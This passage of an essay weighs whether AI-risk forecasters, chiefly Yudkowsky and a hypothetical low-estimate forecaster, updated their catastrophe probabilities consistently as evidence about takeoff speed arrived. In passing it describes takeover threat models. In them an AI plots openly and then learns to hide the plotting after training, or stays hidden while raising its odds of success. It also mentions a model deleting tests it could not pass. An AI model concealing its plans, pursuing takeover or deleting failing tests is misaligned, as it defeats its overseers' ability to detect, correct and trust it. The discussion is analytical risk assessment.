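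Two figures may also be estimates of different things. MIRI's 2025 essay puts extinction at over 90 percent if governments do not respond aggressively and soon, whereas the staff member's 75 percent covers all scenarios, including a decision not to build dangerous AI. If someone gives the conditional figure one year and the overall figure the next, comparing the two does not show whether their view changed.

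### Yudkowsky and Soares

Collier accused Yudkowsky and Soares of failing to update, and Harms answered that their case never needed a fast takeoff. Most of what follows concerns Yudkowsky, because Soares joined MIRI years after the 2008 debate and can hardly be held responsible for what Yudkowsky expected then.

In 2008 Yudkowsky expected a fast takeoff, by which he meant weeks or hours, not years or decades. As Garfinkel quotes him, he tended to picture "a brain in a box in a basement", a scenario in which a small team combines a few deep insights with published research and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself.

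Yudkowsky did expect a run-up, however. When Hanson suggested that Yudkowsky was predicting economic growth of twenty factors of ten in a week, he answered that it would more likely take some number of years to push an AI to a critical point, and that the explosive part would come after that. A few years of slow progress are therefore weaker evidence against his view than people who remember only his basement scenario tend to think.

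The claim that "speed never mattered" does not hold for the case MIRI made in its early years. Garfinkel thinks fast takeoff was arguably the central premise of the early argument, because writers often established it first and built everything else on it. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an early paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe "resulting from an intelligence explosion", which Yudkowsky expected to be quick.

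Yudkowsky's estimate also changed, rising during a decade in which AI progressed more gradually than he had pictured. Garfinkel reports that Yudkowsky remembers a credence in doom of around 50 percent in the early 2010s, and that by 2022 he publicly expressed a credence of virtually 100 percent. Going from even odds to 99 to 1 takes evidence that multiplies the odds by 99. If gradual progress halved his odds, everything else he learned must have multiplied them by about 200. Near-certainty can't explain why his estimate didn't fall in that period. Reassuring evidence can require only a small drop from someone at 98 percent, but at 50 percent his estimate had room to fall much further.

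Yudkowsky named some of the bad news in a published 2021 exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk. He wrote that deep learning had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than the picture he had defended against Hanson. He therefore felt that events had been worse than he expected on the question of when powerful AI would arrive. That is a legitimate offset, because less time to prepare is bad news even if the takeoff itself is smooth. It is unclear how much he thought the smoothness should have reassured him.

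Garfinkel drew a different conclusion from the same history. He thought the arguments of the early 2010s had too many gaps to support even 50 percent. He admitted that he had deliberately picked unflattering examples and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. A commenter objected that anyone who says something original in a new field will have a mixed record. Garfinkel replied that someone can be unusually innovative without having unusually reliable credences, and that only reliability matters for deciding whether the right figure is 5 or 99 percent.

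The 2021 exchange is also the best evidence that Yudkowsky's estimate no longer depended much on speed by then. He and Tallinn separated a "slide", an "edge" and a "fall". On the slide, AI gains interesting abilities as developers scale it up, and Yudkowsky said his model did not strongly constrain how fast this happens. The edge is the point beyond which the AI can get itself to superintelligence, and the fall is what happens next. He was confident of the fall only for AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, and less sure the further below that level the AI was. On this view, the gradual improvement of chatbots is a slide, and nobody yet knows whether there is an edge. He wrote this more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, so he did not invent it to explain ChatGPT away, but the basement picture had begun to look wrong long before he wrote it.

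When Tallinn asked about "slow motion doom", Yudkowsky replied that it would not look slow to anyone watching. He said the AI would stay hidden while it raised its chance of success from 90 percent to 99 and then to 99.9999, and people might be doomed for a week without knowing it.

He also thought it more likely than not that there would be an earlier period in which the AI plots openly, because it has realized that it could gain by taking over but not that it should hide this. He expected its operators to find some excuse to carry on. They might train away the visible plotting and consider the problem solved, when the AI had only learned to hide it.

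If open plotting and its disappearance are both bad signs, Yudkowsky seems to be reasoning like the judges Spee described. He avoids their mistake only if something else would count as good news. His remarks suggest two candidates: operators who see the plotting and respond competently, and tools good enough to read the AI's thoughts. He considered both unlikely, so by the size rule, either should lower his estimate by a large amount if it happens.

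So by 2021 his estimate depended less on speed than on his low opinion of how people would respond to warnings. Covid-19, he pointed out, had killed 600,000 Americans without changing institutions much, and he thought bureaucracies might treat an AI disaster as an opportunity to demand bigger budgets. A gradual takeoff makes it possible to check this forecast. If the incidents of 2026 lead to rules that actually restrain developers, he should become noticeably more hopeful. If the alarm fades and nothing changes, he should become only slightly more pessimistic, since that is what he predicted. The reactions that encouraged Robins are early, weak evidence against his forecast, because he never denied that people would react, only that they would react effectively.

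MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) is more mixed on speed. Rob Bensinger wrote most of it, and Soares and Yudkowsky reviewed it. Much of its argument resembles the book's and would apply to a takeoff of any length. But it also says that human-level AI will probably lead quickly to superintelligence and that developers will have little time to iterate. It adds that AI spent little or no time at the level of the best human professionals in board games and in predicting protein structures. At about the same time, Yudkowsky told Collier that his arguments did not depend on a fast takeoff.

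In the comments under *The Problem*, a critic disputed its claim that AI vastly outstrips humans at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards, arguing that this was false for chess, mathematics, essay writing and programming. A defender of the essay agreed that the claim was exaggerated and proposed saying instead that people usually become unable to compete within a handful of years. The critic replied that this would complicate the whole argument, because superintelligence would then arrive in a world that had lived with roughly human-level AI for years.

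The defender asked whether a three-year window would change the conclusion. One participant thought it would make an AI takeover about three times less likely. That would lower MIRI's 90 percent to 30, so for that participant the estimate depends heavily on speed. Another defender replied that nobody can predict such a period with much confidence, and that people who plan to use it are too sure what it will look like. This may be a good reason to prefer a worldwide pause, but it doesn't support 90 percent, because someone who can't predict the period can't be confident that it will be useless either.

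The most direct argument that speed doesn't matter came from a commenter who was apparently Yudkowsky. The commenter imagined a city raising a dragon. Once the dragon is strong enough to burn the city down, whatever its keepers learned while it was a harmless baby must work the first time. This is true whether the dragon takes a day or ten years to mature, and raising a hundred dragons with different owners doesn't help. The commenter then supposed that two dozen things change between AI whose failures people can observe and AI whose failures kill them. Even if gradual progress reveals half of these changes early enough for developers to notice, and developers foresee half of the rest, six remain that nobody has prepared for.

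Suppose developers have an even chance of coping with each of the six unforeseen changes in a gradual takeoff. Humanity then has a 1.6 percent chance of surviving. A fast takeoff would presumably give fewer early signs, and if it left nine unforeseen changes, the chance would be 0.2 percent. The estimate of catastrophe would be 98.4 percent for a gradual takeoff and 99.8 percent for a fast one. Speed would hardly seem to matter, although survival is eight times as likely in the gradual case. Now suppose developers have a 90 percent chance of coping with each change. Humanity then survives 53 percent of the time with six changes and 39 percent with nine. Speed now changes the estimate by 14 points, and catastrophe is not close to certain in either case.

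Like Harms's asteroid, the dragon shows that humanity faces a critical try, not that people will fail it. A critic pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, because the differences between the two places don't affect it. To show that safeguards will fail, one has to say what would break them once AI is able to take over. The critic accepted one candidate, that the AI may be scheming, but saw no reason why methods that prevented scheming in weaker systems should stop working just when the AI becomes able to win. The reply listed other changes, such as AIs becoming smarter than all of humanity and each generation of AI writing the next. It also argued that current methods already fail, citing an AI model that was deleting tests it could not pass.

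Yudkowsky can therefore fairly say that he had stopped relying on a fast takeoff by 2021, though not by 2008, and he gave his reasons before most of the recent evidence arrived. His estimate of the chance of catastrophe roughly doubled between those dates. He has named some of the bad news that raised it, but not how much each item contributed. He also hasn't made clear how likely he thought catastrophe was under each speed of takeoff when his estimate was 50 percent, so nobody can calculate how much gradual progress should have lowered it. Soares's position depends only on whether the later arguments are sound. He still has to explain why the chance of coping with unforeseen problems should be so low, which the dragon example doesn't do.

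### People with low estimates

The same tests apply to people who were never very worried. Suppose David gave a 60 percent chance to a stall, 35 percent to a gradual takeoff and 5 percent to a fast one, and put the chance of catastrophe in those cases at 0.5, 8 and 30 percent. His overall estimate was 4.6 percent. This is within the range Garfinkel gave in 2022, the low to middle single digits, although he called his views volatile and did not say that they depended on expecting a stall.

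David's low estimate of catastrophe depends mainly on his expectation that AI progress will stall. If he learned that there would be no stall, his estimate should rise to about 11 percent, and if he also learned that takeoff would be gradual, it should be 8 percent. He hasn't learned either yet, since progress may still level off. Suppose he thought that, if a stall was coming, there was an even chance that it would have shown by now. Epoch AI's index of capabilities was still rising at a steady rate in September 2026, so he should halve his odds of a stall. His probability of a stall then falls from 60 to 43 percent, and his catastrophe estimate rises to 6.4 percent.

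If David still says 4.6, he has the same defences as Anna. He may say that he was never relying on a stall for reassurance, because he thinks people can control AI however capable it becomes. In that case he should not have cited every disappointing model as a reason for calm. Or he may say that good news offset the bad, such as chatbots mostly turning out to be helpful and polite. He then has to state how much each piece of news changed his estimate, just as a pessimist does.

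He may also have changed his reasons, from "AI will soon level off" to "AI will be easy to control". Suppose he became certain that AI would not stall, which would raise his estimate to 11 percent, and the new reason lowered it back to 4.6 percent. The new reason must then have cut his odds of catastrophe by a factor of about 2.5. It should have lowered his estimate from 4.6 percent to about 2 percent if he had heard it while he still expected a stall. If it would not have done that, he decided to keep his number first and found the reason afterwards.

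A move from 4.6 to 6.4 percent raises David's estimated risk of catastrophe by about 40 percent, though his changes look small next to Anna's because his estimates are low. Anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing catastrophe should care about that increase as much as about a large fall from a high estimate.
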